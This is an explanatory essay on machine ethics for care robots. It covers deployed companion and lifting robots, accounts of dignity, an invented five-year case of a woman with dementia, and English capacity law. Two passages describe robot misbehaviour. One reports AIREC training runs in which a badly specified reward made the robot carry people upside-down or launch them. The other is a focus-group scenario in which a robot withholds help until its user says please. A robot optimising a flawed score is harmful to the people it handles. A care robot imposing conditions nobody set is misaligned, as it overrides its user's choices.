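# Machine ethics for care robots: designing for dignity and best interests over long periods

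## What care robots decide and why the length of care matters

A care robot helps an older, ill or disabled person or keeps them company. Some talk to people and give reminders, some watch for falls or wandering, and a few lift or feed people. Ageing societies are running short of carers, which is the usual argument for building these robots. Another argument, which Misselhorn sets out in *Machine Ethics in Care*, is that a robot could let people stay longer in their own homes. That works only if no human carer has to supervise it all day. A robot that works alone will eventually face someone who refuses medication or does not answer when it speaks, and what it does next will matter to that person.

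Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account in choices like these. In care, the two main standards are dignity and best interests. Dignity means both the equal worth every person has and the degree to which others treat a person as having it. Best interests is the standard for deciding on behalf of someone who cannot decide, and it includes their wishes and values as well as their health.

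### What is in use in 2026

Companion robots are the most widespread care robots. Older people in thousands of American homes use ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop device, according to Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). ElliQ chats, suggests activities and gives reminders about medicine and appointments. Unlike most smart speakers, it starts conversations itself. Its maker, Intuition Robotics (2026), reported "landmark statewide reimbursement" in Washington State in July. The company also says that 95% of participants felt less lonely, though it has a commercial interest in that figure. The Sealy Center, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch, is now recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the device for about eight weeks and report what does and doesn't fit into their day.

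South Korea's best-known companion robot is Hyodol, a soft doll that speaks like a grandchild. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), based on AFP reporting, gives the startup's count of about 14,500 dolls in use, some privately owned, some rented out by local governments and some in nursing homes. The doll reminds its owner about meals and medicine. It talks partly through ChatGPT and partly from scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote after interviewing older people. In one early script, the doll tells a returning owner that it has waited all day and would like to come along next time. Kim made the doll dependent on purpose because, she says, many older Koreans spent their lives providing for others and feel empty once nobody needs them. She may well be right, but this is still one designer's decision about other people's emotional lives, applied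 through thousands of dolls.

Care homes use companion robots too. Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) describes talking robots as a fixed part of some facilities. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots with people who have the disease. In *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) report seeing robots lead tai chi, recite a poem and play Chinese chess with residents at a nursing home in Shenzhen. They present the robots as part of daily life there, although one robot had arrived that morning.

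Monitoring is more often a function than a separate machine. South Korean authorities give AI devices to older people who live alone, and some of the devices monitor for signs of a "lonely death", in which someone dies and nobody notices for a long time. The country recorded more than 3,920 such deaths in 2024. Older people seem to want this kind of help most. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 104 people aged 65 and over in which safety and emergencies came first. The monitoring they most often wanted was safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed (32.7%), although the bathroom is the most private room in the house.

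A robot in Durham, New Hampshire, can also move around the home of Brian Marquis, 59, who has a brain injury from a car crash and now has dementia. Several times a day the robot, a wheeled Stretch 4 that he and his wife Brenda call Robbie, rolls out of the hallway and asks whether he wants to exercise, or prompts him to eat lunch or drink water. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it as a pilot. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the useful and lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream" and adds that a humanoid robot that trips could injure a person with limited mobility.

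Nursing-home staff most want machines for physical help, which is what the machines do worst. For the 115 care workers in the Korean survey's companion study, moving people between bed, wheelchair and bath was the heaviest burden and the first task they would hand over. The most advanced attempt is a prototype humanoid called AIREC. In *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), it lifted a 15 kg medical mannequin from a hospital bed into a wheelchair without human intervention, which the team believes is a first for a humanoid. The robot replayed movements worked out in simulation, without adjusting to what happened, and some runs failed. To hold a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, and the present motors are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, but the team considers safety the harder problem, because a neural network comes with no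 guarantee that a small change in the situation won't produce a dangerous movement.

People have also used other physical care robots for short periods. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding robot that was used in homes for five days with two users, and a Cornell University team kept a feeding robot in a home for a month. According to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the Japanese care-home operator Charm Care has been experimenting with humanoid robots since July 2026 and is investing ¥300 million in their maker. The stated aim is to assist staff.

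Care robots rely on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Japanese robots lifted people from beds between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver raised the legs and made the fine adjustments. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) reviews a dementia robot whose help was well judged because a human operator chose it remotely. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left an autonomous robot for a week with each of nine people with dementia, to lead daily sessions of mental exercises. The participants completed nearly half the sessions, more than is typical when a family carer leads them, but relatives often had to help start a session.

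### Kinds of moral agent

Machine ethics classifies machines by how morality enters their behaviour. The usual scheme comes from the philosopher James Moor. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 such systems, sets it out in four levels. A moral impact agent has moral consequences that nobody designed into it. For example, a feeding robot is a moral impact agent if its arrival ends someone's daily half-hour with a human carer, even if it feeds them well.

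An implicit moral agent has moral concern built into its design, but that concern is not part of its reasoning. AIREC is a good example because Miller and colleagues also recorded what happened without that concern. They trained the robot in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for how well it did. A baseline version earned its transport score just for bringing the body nearer the wheelchair. The team trained this version five times on the longer version of the task. One result carried the person upside-down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, one flipped the person through a full turn, and one succeeded. The engineers then chose points on the body that the arms should stay near, partly for comfort, and made the transport score fade out as the largest gap between arms and body grew past about 30 cm. After that,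 the robot carried people in its arms. The finished program still has no representation of comfort or respect, so the robot cannot weigh either against anything else.

An explicit moral agent does have such a representation. Misselhorn compares it with a chess program, which represents the position and picks a move that serves winning. An explicit moral agent likewise represents its options and picks one by moral criteria. An early example is Jeremy, an advice program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each option, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy multiplies each rating by its likelihood, adds up the results for each option and recommends the option with the highest total.

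Suppose a care robot must decide whether to remind a man about his tablet again. The reminder will probably annoy him (−1 × 0.8) and may relieve his daughter (+1 × 0.5), for a total of −0.3. Silence may please him (+0.5) and worry her (−0.5), for a total of 0, so the robot stays silent. But if the user puts the daughter's relief at 2 instead of 1, the reminder scores +0.2 and the robot gives it. Misselhorn objects that the estimates may be biased even though the arithmetic is impartial, since people tend to underrate harm to others when they stand to gain.

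Moor's last category, the full moral agent, has consciousness and free will and can justify what it does. So far only humans qualify. The distinction between explicit and full agents matters most for care, because an explicit agent follows its norms without questioning them and cannot bear responsibility. Misselhorn argues that designers do not make all of such a machine's decisions. The programmers of the best Go programs, for example, could not have prescribed the moves, since the programs play far better than they do. If she is right, a care robot that is an explicit agent will make some choices that no designer foresaw, and a person will still have to answer for them. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should build such a machine.

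There are three broad ways to build moral decision-making into a care robot, a division that Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2005. A top-down design applies principles to cases. It might reason that actions with feature *x* are wrong, this action has feature *x*, and so this action is wrong. Deciding whether an action has the feature is difficult, because opening a door can be help or intrusion depending on the context. A bottom-up design learns from examples, typically by training a neural network on human moral judgments, and applies what it has learned to new cases. It handles context better, but nobody can easily predict or explain what it has learned, which is a drawback in a machine that hands out medicine. A hybrid design sets a framework of values in advance and uses learning to adapt it to the setting or the person. Misselhorn prefers hybrids for care, and expects any of these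 methods to work better in one limited domain than as a general solver of moral problems.

### Ordinary choices

A care robot in a flat with one resident rarely faces dramatic dilemmas. Most of its decisions look like interface design, such as when to remind the resident and in what tone. FC1, a family carer in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), wanted a robot that could sit in the kitchen and just remind people. Another participant said it should know whether the person "likes being told or asked". Telling people to take their tablets may mean more tablets get taken, but asking leaves them room to refuse. A third participant hoped a robot might get someone back to bed at night without waking the carer, so that the person could go on living at home. That hope is reasonable, but the robot would be steering one person partly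 so that another could sleep.

A second choice of this kind is whom to tell. Hyodol passes recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain to welfare workers, and its users agree to this beforehand. The University of New Hampshire announced a design in which the robot reminds the patient aloud and alerts a caregiver elsewhere if a few attempts bring no response. A daughter might then learn that her parent has missed a tablet. Some people would welcome that, and others would feel reported on.

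A mobile robot also has to decide when to enter a room. The Korean respondents who wanted safety checks in the bathroom came from the same group in which 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies. Someone behind a closed bathroom door may have fallen or may be bathing, and a robot that waits to find out risks delaying help after a fall.

A care robot also has to decide when to stop asking. *StretchBot* (2026) describes a robot coach for morning stretches that runs on a language model, with written instructions not to offer the same help twice unless the user expresses a new need. That rule seems right for stretching. In a medicine robot, it would let a forgotten dose go after a single try, whereas the New Hampshire design would try again and then call someone. Developers can't avoid the moral question by having the robot do nothing in doubtful cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues point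 out that a decision not to act also has a moral side, and this clearly applies to silence about a missed dose.

### Why years differ from a single choice

A developer could examine each of these choices alone, find each one defensible, and still build a robot that treats someone badly. One reason is that small effects add up. *Remindful* (2026), a reminder system on tablet computers for people with dementia, delivered 144 reminders in four weeks in one household and 979 in eight weeks in another. The second figure is about 17 a day, which would come to some 32,000 over five years. Two households are too few to show what is typical, but they give a sense of scale. A slightly bossy phrase hardly matters once, but at that rate it becomes part of how a person is used to being spoken to. The effects of a robot's company can also add up. In the Korean survey, 29.8% of older people worried that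 fewer people would come to see them. A son might visit less after a few hundred evenings on which his mother seemed well looked after, even though no single chat with the robot would have kept him away.

The person also changes. Carers in the disorientation study said that people in the early stages of dementia did well with tablets and memory clocks, but that the ability to learn new technology declines as the disease advances. The best time to introduce a robot is therefore before the person needs it much, but that person may later want something different from the preferences it collected, or be unable to say what they want. Consent is difficult for the same reason. If a woman agrees to share recordings about her sleep and mood, her agreement no longer means the same thing four years later, when she has forgotten it exists and so cannot cancel it. Short studies cannot show much of this,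 because a week with Co-STAR or eight weeks with ElliQ is long enough to learn whether people like a machine but too short to observe most of them decline.

The robot also changes over time. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, warns of a machine in someone's home that is "constantly broken or is out of date". But keeping it up to date can also cause problems. Hyodol's maker trains the doll's chatbot on users' voice recordings, and a doll that talks through ChatGPT may talk differently when OpenAI replaces the model, even though nobody has touched the doll. The owner has to get used to each update, and the later it comes, the less able she may be to do so. Updates can also invalidate earlier tests, because by the fourth year the robot is not quite the one that passed in the first.

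### The case of Ruth

The following case is invented. Ruth is 81 and has type 2 diabetes and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking that other people notice, though she can still manage most of her day herself. She lives alone. Her daughter Miriam lives an hour away, and a nurse visits once a month. Ruth's care robot has wheels, a screen and one arm. It can fetch a glass of water or her pill box, but it cannot lift her. It reminds her about tablets and meals, talks with her, listens for falls and can send messages to Miriam and the nurse.

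In the first year, Ruth tells the technician that the robot may remind her once, politely, but must stay out of the bathroom and not tell Miriam about every missed tablet. When asked to choose, she ranks privacy and independence above safety. Missing one tablet does her little harm, but missing them for a month could harm her. In the second year, she refuses her tablets on some mornings because they upset her stomach, and she can explain this clearly.

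By the third year Ruth forgets more and sometimes asks for a dose she has already taken. Miriam wants daily reports. A software update gives the robot a new voice, and for a week Ruth asks who is in the flat. In the fourth year she starts getting up at night, and a neighbour meets her on the stairs in her nightdress.

In the fifth year Ruth is 85. She still knows whether she wants tea or a walk, and she laughs at the robot's jokes, but she can no longer say what the tablets are for. Some mornings she takes them, and on others she pushes the pill box away and says no. The instructions she gave in the first year about the bathroom and Miriam are still in the robot's settings.

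## What dignity requires of a robot's conduct

Ruth's first-year instructions about reminders and the bathroom were about dignity, although she never used the word. Few owners will be so clear, and a developer still has to decide what the robot does in situations the instructions don't cover. Philosophers who write about care robots offer three main accounts of dignity to work from. These philosophers mostly agree about which treatment is bad, but they give different reasons why, and those reasons lead to different designs.

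### Three accounts of dignity

*Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019) starts from the idea that everyone has an equal worth, which they can't lose however badly others treat them. This worth demands that other people protect a person as a vulnerable being with needs, respect her as an agent who runs her own life, and engage with her as someone who thinks and feels. Each demand has a negative and a positive side. A robot that hurts a woman while lifting her breaches the negative side, which Laitinen and colleagues call a violation. If it leaves her unhurt but alone all day, it breaches the positive side by neglecting her. A developer therefore can't protect dignity by building a robot that does as little as possible.

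A robot that isn't a moral agent has no duties, but Laitinen and colleagues argue that these demands can still apply to it as "ought-to-be norms", which describe how a thing should be. A clock, for example, ought to show the right time, although only the clockmaker has a duty to make it do so. Similarly, a care robot ought not to harm people or block their choices, but the duties to ensure this fall on those who make, sell, own and regulate it.

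Amanda Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, finds the usual lists of kinds of dignity too confusing for judging a robot, so she turns to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, freedom of movement, emotional attachment, play and affiliation, which covers both company and "the social bases of self-respect". A life with dignity needs a threshold level of each. Having a capability is different from using it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could eat. Likewise, a woman who lets a robot fetch her tea because she is tired could still make it herself, while a woman whose robot keeps her away from the kettle could not, even though a log of cups delivered would be the same for both.

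The capability approach covers people with dementia, because Nussbaum does not make dignity depend on rationality. She also treats contentment with caution, since people often learn to want only what they think they can get. Sharkey acknowledges that the list of capabilities omits privacy, that the feeling of humiliation gets little attention, and that Nussbaum resists trading one capability for another, which care often requires. Nussbaum has since accepted that some capabilities may come first in tragic choices. Mobility might be one, because it makes many others possible.

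The third account is social dignity, which rises and falls with how other people treat someone. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, divide it into dignity-of-self (self-respect and self-worth) and dignity-in-relation (the respect that others convey). They prefer it to autonomy because carers often treat a person with dementia as having no autonomy left, but she can still gain or lose social dignity. They think a robot that brings her dinner and waits until she has finished serves her dignity better than a nurse who hurries her.

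Felber and colleagues also think social dignity gives clearer guidance than capabilities do, which is doubtful. They imagine Anna, who buys her grandmother a robot and then visits less often, though the visits are livelier. They judge the robot good for the grandmother's dignity because it helps to maintain the relationship. But nobody can know when Anna buys the robot whether it will have this effect, and the concept of social dignity doesn't help her find out.

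### Does the word add anything?

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics. According to the summary of her case in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, people at worst use the word as a slogan in place of an argument. Otherwise they use it in place of a more exact term, such as respect for autonomy or confidentiality, and could drop it "without any loss of content". *Dignity, Robots and Care for the Elderly*, from SHERPA, a European project on the ethics of smart information systems, makes a similar complaint about the debate over care robots. Critics invoke dignity when they picture lonely people left with machines, and supporters invoke it when a robot deals with incontinence. SHERPA adds that Canada's Supreme Court decided in 2008 that dignity was too confusing to apply in discrimination cases.

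Killmister, in *Dignity*, replies with the example of a patient whom staff leave half-naked on a hospital trolley. This is humiliating because the patient has to abandon standards of decency that she keeps every day. Killmister defines dignity as the capacity to live by one's own standards. Everyone keeps this capacity, but circumstances can stop people from using it. The definition helps developers, who can ask each person what her standards are, as the technician in effect asked Ruth. It is less helpful with people who can no longer form standards. As one possible answer, Killmister considers conceding that they lack dignity in this sense and protecting them through other values. That would be a large concession, because many users of care robots have dementia.

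The philosopher Linda Barclay, quoted in BioEdge, offers another reply. She points out that hospitals often treat patients as social inferiors, and argues that respecting someone's autonomy is not the same as treating her with dignity. A nurse could obtain valid consent for every step of a procedure and still treat the patient with contempt throughout.

Macklin could answer that contempt is a failure of respect for persons, so part of the dispute is about labels. A developer who dislikes the word "dignity" could leave it out of the specification, but would still need rules against exposure, contempt and talking over someone's head, because a rule about consent doesn't cover them.

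### Washing and the argument from shame

Laitinen and colleagues would call it neglect to leave a person who can't wash without help, and a violation for a machine to handle them roughly. Sharkey's approach focuses on what the help makes possible. She cites Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had a stroke and lost an appeal over night-time care. For McDonald, dignity meant going to bed knowing that she had help to get to the toilet. A machine that gave her this help would expand what she could do, but it could limit someone else's life if it replaced the only person who ever touched them.

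Felber and colleagues go further and argue that a robot may be better than a person for intimate care. Adults learn to use the toilet, shower and dress alone, and that solitude helps them keep their self-respect. A human helper ends that solitude, but a robot is a tool, so using one feels closer to managing alone. They limit the argument to tasks that people normally do in private. They think meals, hairdressing and medical examinations should mostly stay with human carers because contact with people matters there.

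Some evidence suggests that shame affects how people use care. According to *Shame, health literacy and consent*, even expecting to feel ashamed can lead people to avoid health professionals. *Do you wanna dance?*, a study of robot counselling in pharmacies, found it valuable that customers buying emergency contraception did not have to feel ashamed or judged. Those customers were young and fully dressed, so the finding is weak evidence about an 85-year-old being helped in the shower.

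One objection to washing robots is that they can isolate people. A robot ends the embarrassment of being washed by a carer, but if washing is the only reason the carer visits, it also ends the visits. Felber and colleagues accept this and mention the worry that managers would use the time saved to give each nurse more patients. Touch can matter too, since Laitinen and colleagues point out that it may be the most effective way for people with severe dementia to communicate.

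A machine can also make someone feel like an object, for instance by moving her without permission. Felber and colleagues want users to be able to start and stop the robot at any time, but they admit that this takes mental abilities that many people in care lose. Ruth could have told a washing robot to stop in her first year, but by the fifth she might not know what the arm coming towards her was.

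People feel less watched by machines that look less human, so Felber and colleagues recommend a non-humanoid design for intimate care. But a robot that looks like a bathroom fitting can still record its user, who may be less likely to suspect it.

Another objection is that using a robot spares people from being seen but does not remove their shame. *Shame anxiety, stigma and clinical encounters* recommends that health staff learn to acknowledge shame, avoid causing it and address it when it arises. A good carer who chats about the garden while she works can show someone that there is nothing to be ashamed of. A family that buys a robot so that nobody has to look may suggest to the person that there is something to be ashamed of.

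The argument from shame is therefore most convincing for people who are physically frail but mentally clear and have plenty of other company. Even for them, it mostly concerns future machines. The humanoid AIREC has lifted only a light mannequin, and taking a frail person to the toilet, cleaning her and putting her back to bed is much harder. If a robot becomes able to do this, the obvious course is to offer it alongside a human carer and let people change their minds.

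### A camera in the bedroom

A bedroom camera needs no new technology, and Laitinen and colleagues' demands count both for and against installing one. If a woman falls and lies on the floor until morning, the people responsible for her have arguably neglected her, but a camera that films her undressing is an intrusion. Sharkey can derive a need for privacy only from Nussbaum's capability of self-respect and "nonhumiliation", whereas bodily health has its own place on the list. Still, the capability approach distinguishes fasting from starving because a person who fasts could choose to eat, and the same distinction is useful for cameras. A woman who leaves her camera on has a choice that she would lack with one she cannot switch off, even if both record the same things. Social dignity depends mainly on who watches and how they treat her afterwards.

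Cameras can also protect dignity. In 2012 the BBC broadcast footage from a camera hidden by the daughter of Maria Worroll, a care-home resident with Alzheimer's disease. It showed carers washing Worroll without speaking to her, pulling her about roughly and slapping her. This is a strong argument for a camera where a family fears abuse, but a weaker one for filming someone every night in case she falls. To detect falls, a developer could use a sensor that registers movement without taking pictures, and program the camera to turn on only if the person seems to be on the floor and doesn't answer.

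### A reminder in front of visitors

Suppose that in the second year Ruth has two friends over for tea, and the robot announces in front of them that she hasn't taken her diabetes tablet. The information is true, she agreed to reminders, and nobody has touched her. Social dignity explains the harm best, because her friends may now see her a little more as a patient. The capability approach covers the harm only as a failure of non-humiliation, and Sharkey concedes that it doesn't seem to cover how someone appears to others.

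It would be worse if the robot turned to Miriam and asked whether her mother had taken the tablet. Laitinen and colleagues note that people often speak to an older person's escort instead of the older person, and a robot could easily copy the habit. The 2012 Dignity Code from Britain's National Pensioners Convention lists speaking about older people in their presence "as if they were not there" among unacceptable practices.

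A more considerate robot would treat the tablet as due within a range of times. If the nurse allows any time between four and six, and the robot hears other voices at four, it can wait for the friends to leave. If they are still there at a quarter to six, it can ask to speak to Ruth in the kitchen. Some medicines can't wait that long, and for those Ruth could choose a discreet signal in advance.

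### What older people and carers said

ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a robot for older people's homes, held 21 focus groups on similar cases, with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK (Draper and Sorell, 2016, *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*). Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and other unpaid carers, and some of paid carers. The older participants were aged 62 to 95, according to Jenkins and Draper (2015), *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, which uses the same data. The groups discussed four invented stories, so the results show how people judge such robots in the abstract, and those judgements may change after a year of living with one.

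In one story, Nina, who is 70 and has had a stroke, is rude to her daughter and her cleaners. Her robot refuses to help until she says please. Participants generally disapproved of using a robot to change what someone is like. A Dutch paid carer said that this was Nina's choice and that a robot shouldn't have power over "an adult woman". Some participants also feared that the refusal could put her in danger.

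In another scenario, Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and tells her nurse she walks more than she does. The robot has a record of what she really did. One older participant called this kind of recording "very Big Brother-ish". A paid carer suggested that Marie and the nurse could look at a printout together, which would be less invasive than having the robot announce that Marie had ignored it three times. The nurse would learn the same facts either way, but with the printout Marie would take part in the conversation. This design change is easy to make, and it addresses much of what is wrong with the reminder at Ruth's tea.

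Older participants were more willing than the carers to let the robot monitor health and pass information to professionals. Jenkins and Draper found this surprising, since the older people's privacy was at stake, but it fits what older Koreans said about bathroom checks. They did not all agree, and one called such monitoring "unethical".

Jenkins and Draper also report a conversation about a man who falls in the shower. Two older participants in a British group thought his son, not his daughter-in-law, should help him up, because he would be naked. This complicates the argument from shame, because although a robot might spare him embarrassment in front of his daughter-in-law, his son's help would too.

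Draper and Sorell set out to examine six values, which were autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness, but not dignity. They report that participants apparently raised no entirely new value, which Macklin might take as support. But the researchers began their analysis with those six headings, so they could easily have put a remark about nakedness under privacy.

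Laitinen and colleagues draw on Pirhonen's separate interviews with residents of assisted living, which show how small the details relevant to dignity can be. One woman who could no longer move around still kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend where to put everything. A robot could do the friend's job, provided it put things where the woman wanted them and not where it could reach them most easily.

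### From demands to proxies

A developer can program a robot to respond to things it can detect, such as a closed door, another voice or a hand pulling away. These serve as proxies for dignity, which the robot can't measure. The proxies in the following table draw on the three accounts and the focus groups. Each row would still need exact conditions and exceptions before a program could use it.

| Demand | What the robot can detect | What it should do | What the proxy misses |
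|---|---|---|---|
| Don't handle her as an object | A yes or a nod; stiffening or pulling away | Say what comes next, wait for assent at each step, stop if she withdraws | She may agree only because nobody else will help |
| Keep her body private | A closed door; signs that she is undressing | Stay out or cover the lens, and show her that it is covered | She may still feel watched, and other sensors may still record |
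| Don't expose her in front of others | Other voices or faces in the room | Delay the message if that is safe, or speak to her alone | Visitors may guess what a discreet signal means |
| Treat her as an adult | The name and tone she has chosen; who is being discussed | Speak to her directly and never demand politeness | Polite words can accompany a childish activity |
| Leave her in charge of the task | Which steps she does herself, and how long they take | Wait, and help only where she needs or wants it | On a bad day, struggling may be the humiliating part |
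| Don't leave her isolated | Days since anyone visited | Ask whether she wants company and help her arrange it | A visit can be cold, and some people like being alone |
| Let her refuse the robot | A stop word, a button or a pushing gesture | Stop at once without asking for a reason | She may not remember how to stop it, or may fear losing its help |

The requirements in the table can conflict. Stopping whenever Ruth pushes the robot away respects her refusal, but may leave her half-washed and cold. If the robot waits for her to button her own cardigan, she may not be ready when visitors arrive. The table doesn't rank the requirements, so the developer has to decide which one takes priority.

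A robot's appearance can undermine dignity in ways that no rule about its behaviour can correct. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found a concern that toy-like or childlike designs may infantilise users. The Korean doll Hyodol, for example, could speak politely to its owner and still embarrass her in front of a neighbour, though another owner might be proud of it.

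### Why a robot can pass every test and still humiliate someone

Even if a robot could wash Ruth in the fifth year and satisfied every row, she might still find being washed humiliating. Suppose it uses the name she likes, asks before each step, and would stop if she pushed it away. The door is closed, the lens is covered, she washes her own face, and Miriam came on Sunday. Perhaps Ruth said yes because the alternative was to stay dirty. After the fourteenth polite question in ten minutes, the politeness itself may remind her how little she can do.

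The proxies describe what the robot does, but humiliation also depends on what the robot's actions mean to the person. If Killmister is right that dignity lies in living by one's own standards, a robot could wash two people in the same way and only one of them would lose dignity. A retired nurse who believes that people should wash one another might hate being washed by a robot, while her neighbour finds it a relief.

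The table also covers only what happens after the robot arrives. Laitinen and colleagues quote the philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that to violate someone's dignity is to ignore her, making her "invisible" when others justify the arrangements she lives under. If Miriam and a care agency chose the washing robot without asking Ruth, they wronged her before anyone switched it on, and polite behavior by the robot can't put that right.

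Andtfolk and Estman (2026) argue more generally in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* that robots can follow rules that respect privacy and autonomy but "do not relate to dignity", so they can only support the conditions in which people give dignified care. Robert Sparrow likewise denies that a machine can give anyone recognition. Even a developer who rejects both views faces a practical difficulty. A human carer may notice that Ruth has gone quiet and realise that the procedure is the problem. A robot with a fixed list of proxies will register no refusal and carry on. One with a good language model could ask her afterwards how the wash was, but she might not want to complain to the machine she depends on. Someone who knows her well should ask instead, with the robot out of the room, and should watch her face if she can't find the words.

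## Judging best interests when the person changes

In the first year, Ruth can say how she wants things done, and her answer settles the matter. By the fifth, she may want one thing at breakfast and another at bedtime, and neither may match what she asked for when she was well. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several standards for such cases, though not with robots in mind. These standards lead to the same decisions in Ruth's first year, but to different ones as her memory fails.

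### The Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people in England and Wales who may be unable to decide for themselves, opens with five principles. Carers must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They can't treat her as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her, or merely because her decision is unwise. Whatever they do for someone who lacks capacity must be in her best interests. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the same purpose as effectively while restricting her rights and freedom less.

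Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Act, a person lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Any one of these is enough, but she only needs to retain the information briefly. Ruth could agree to a new tablet in the morning, forget why by lunchtime, and still have had capacity when she agreed. In the fifth year she can probably decide whether to go for a walk but not whether to stop her diabetes treatment. Giving a robot a single setting for "has capacity" would therefore be inconsistent with the law.

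If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must work through a checklist:

- They must not rely merely on her age, appearance or behaviour, or on assumptions about her condition.
- They must ask whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when, because the decision might be able to wait.
- They must encourage her to take part as fully as she can.
- If the decision is about life-sustaining treatment, a wish to bring about her death must not motivate them.
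- They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her.
- Where practicable and appropriate, they must consult the people she named, her carers, others interested in her welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy.

According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, no factor on the list carries more weight than another, although a well-considered written statement is likely to count for a good deal. Under the notes, a carer isn't expected to consult the family about what to watch on television, but is expected to when a series of minor decisions "cumulatively become significant", which describes much of what a care robot does. Someone should therefore consult Miriam before changing how the robot gives thousands of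 reminders, even though nobody would ring her about one.

Ruth's instructions to the robot have less legal force than she might think. An adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a specified medical treatment, and clinicians must follow it if it is valid and fits the circumstances. An instruction to keep a robot out of a room isn't a refusal of treatment, so once she can no longer decide the matter herself, it becomes a past wish for others to weigh. The Act's main Code of Practice, which dates from 2007, gives professionals no advice on such cases. The government has never updated it, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*.

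### Who assesses capacity

The Act protects a carer from liability if she takes reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that her action is in the person's best interests. So whoever is about to act usually assesses capacity. A care worker judges whether Ruth can decide about a wash, a doctor or nurse judges whether she can decide about treatment, and anyone who wants to switch on a bedroom sensor has to judge whether she can decide about that. If they can't agree, the Court of Protection can decide.

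A robot cannot take over this role. The Act's protection depends on a person's reasonable belief, and only a human adult can hold a lasting power of attorney for someone's welfare, so Ruth couldn't appoint the robot. When the robot acts alone at night, the last person to have made a decision may be the technician who chose its settings months ago, but capacity depends on how Ruth is now. A developer can reduce this problem by preventing the robot from doing anything on its own that would be justified only if she lacked capacity.

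The robot's record can still be useful evidence. Suppose that in one month Ruth asked for a second dose on nine days, nearly always after four in the afternoon, and refused her tablets on six mornings. A nurse could use this to choose a good time of day to talk to her, and to ask about her stomach. But the record can't show whether Ruth understood what the tablets were for, because the robot only offered them. The six refusals look the same whether she was confused or, as in the second year, had a good reason. The robot should therefore log "pushed the box away and said no", not "confused" or "non-compliant", since a nurse may copy the label into her notes as though somebody had assessed it. The robot may also cause some of the failures it records. If Ruth can't make out its new voice, the log will contain many questions she didn't answer.

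### Substituted judgment and the UN convention

Substituted judgment means making the decision the person would make in the present circumstances if she still had capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, sets out the orthodox order for people who once had capacity. A surrogate follows the patient's advance directive if there is one. If there isn't, the surrogate tries to use substituted judgment, based on what the patient valued, and turns to best interests only when too little is known to do that. Traditionally, judging best interests meant asking what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain.

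English law has no such order. The explanatory notes expressly reject substituted judgment and describe best interests as an objective test. In practice the difference is smaller than this suggests, because the checklist includes the person's own values, and in *Aintree v James* (2013) the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. The standards conflict when following someone's old values would now make them miserable. If a man refused all help on principle for sixty years, substituted judgment suggests leaving him alone even when he is cold and frightened, while a best-interests decision could give weight to his principles and still send someone to help him.

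The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, sets a third standard. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, states must support them in using it, and safeguards must respect their "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this strictly in its first general comment, in 2014, which called on states to stop making best-interests decisions for adults. If supporters can't find out what someone wants despite real effort, they should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. The committee also rejects mental capacity tests as a reason to take decisions away from people, which would remove the step on which the English Act depends. Some governments disagree, and Canada reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making. Article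 12 also doesn't settle what to do when a person's lasting will conflicts with her current preference, which is the difficulty in dementia.

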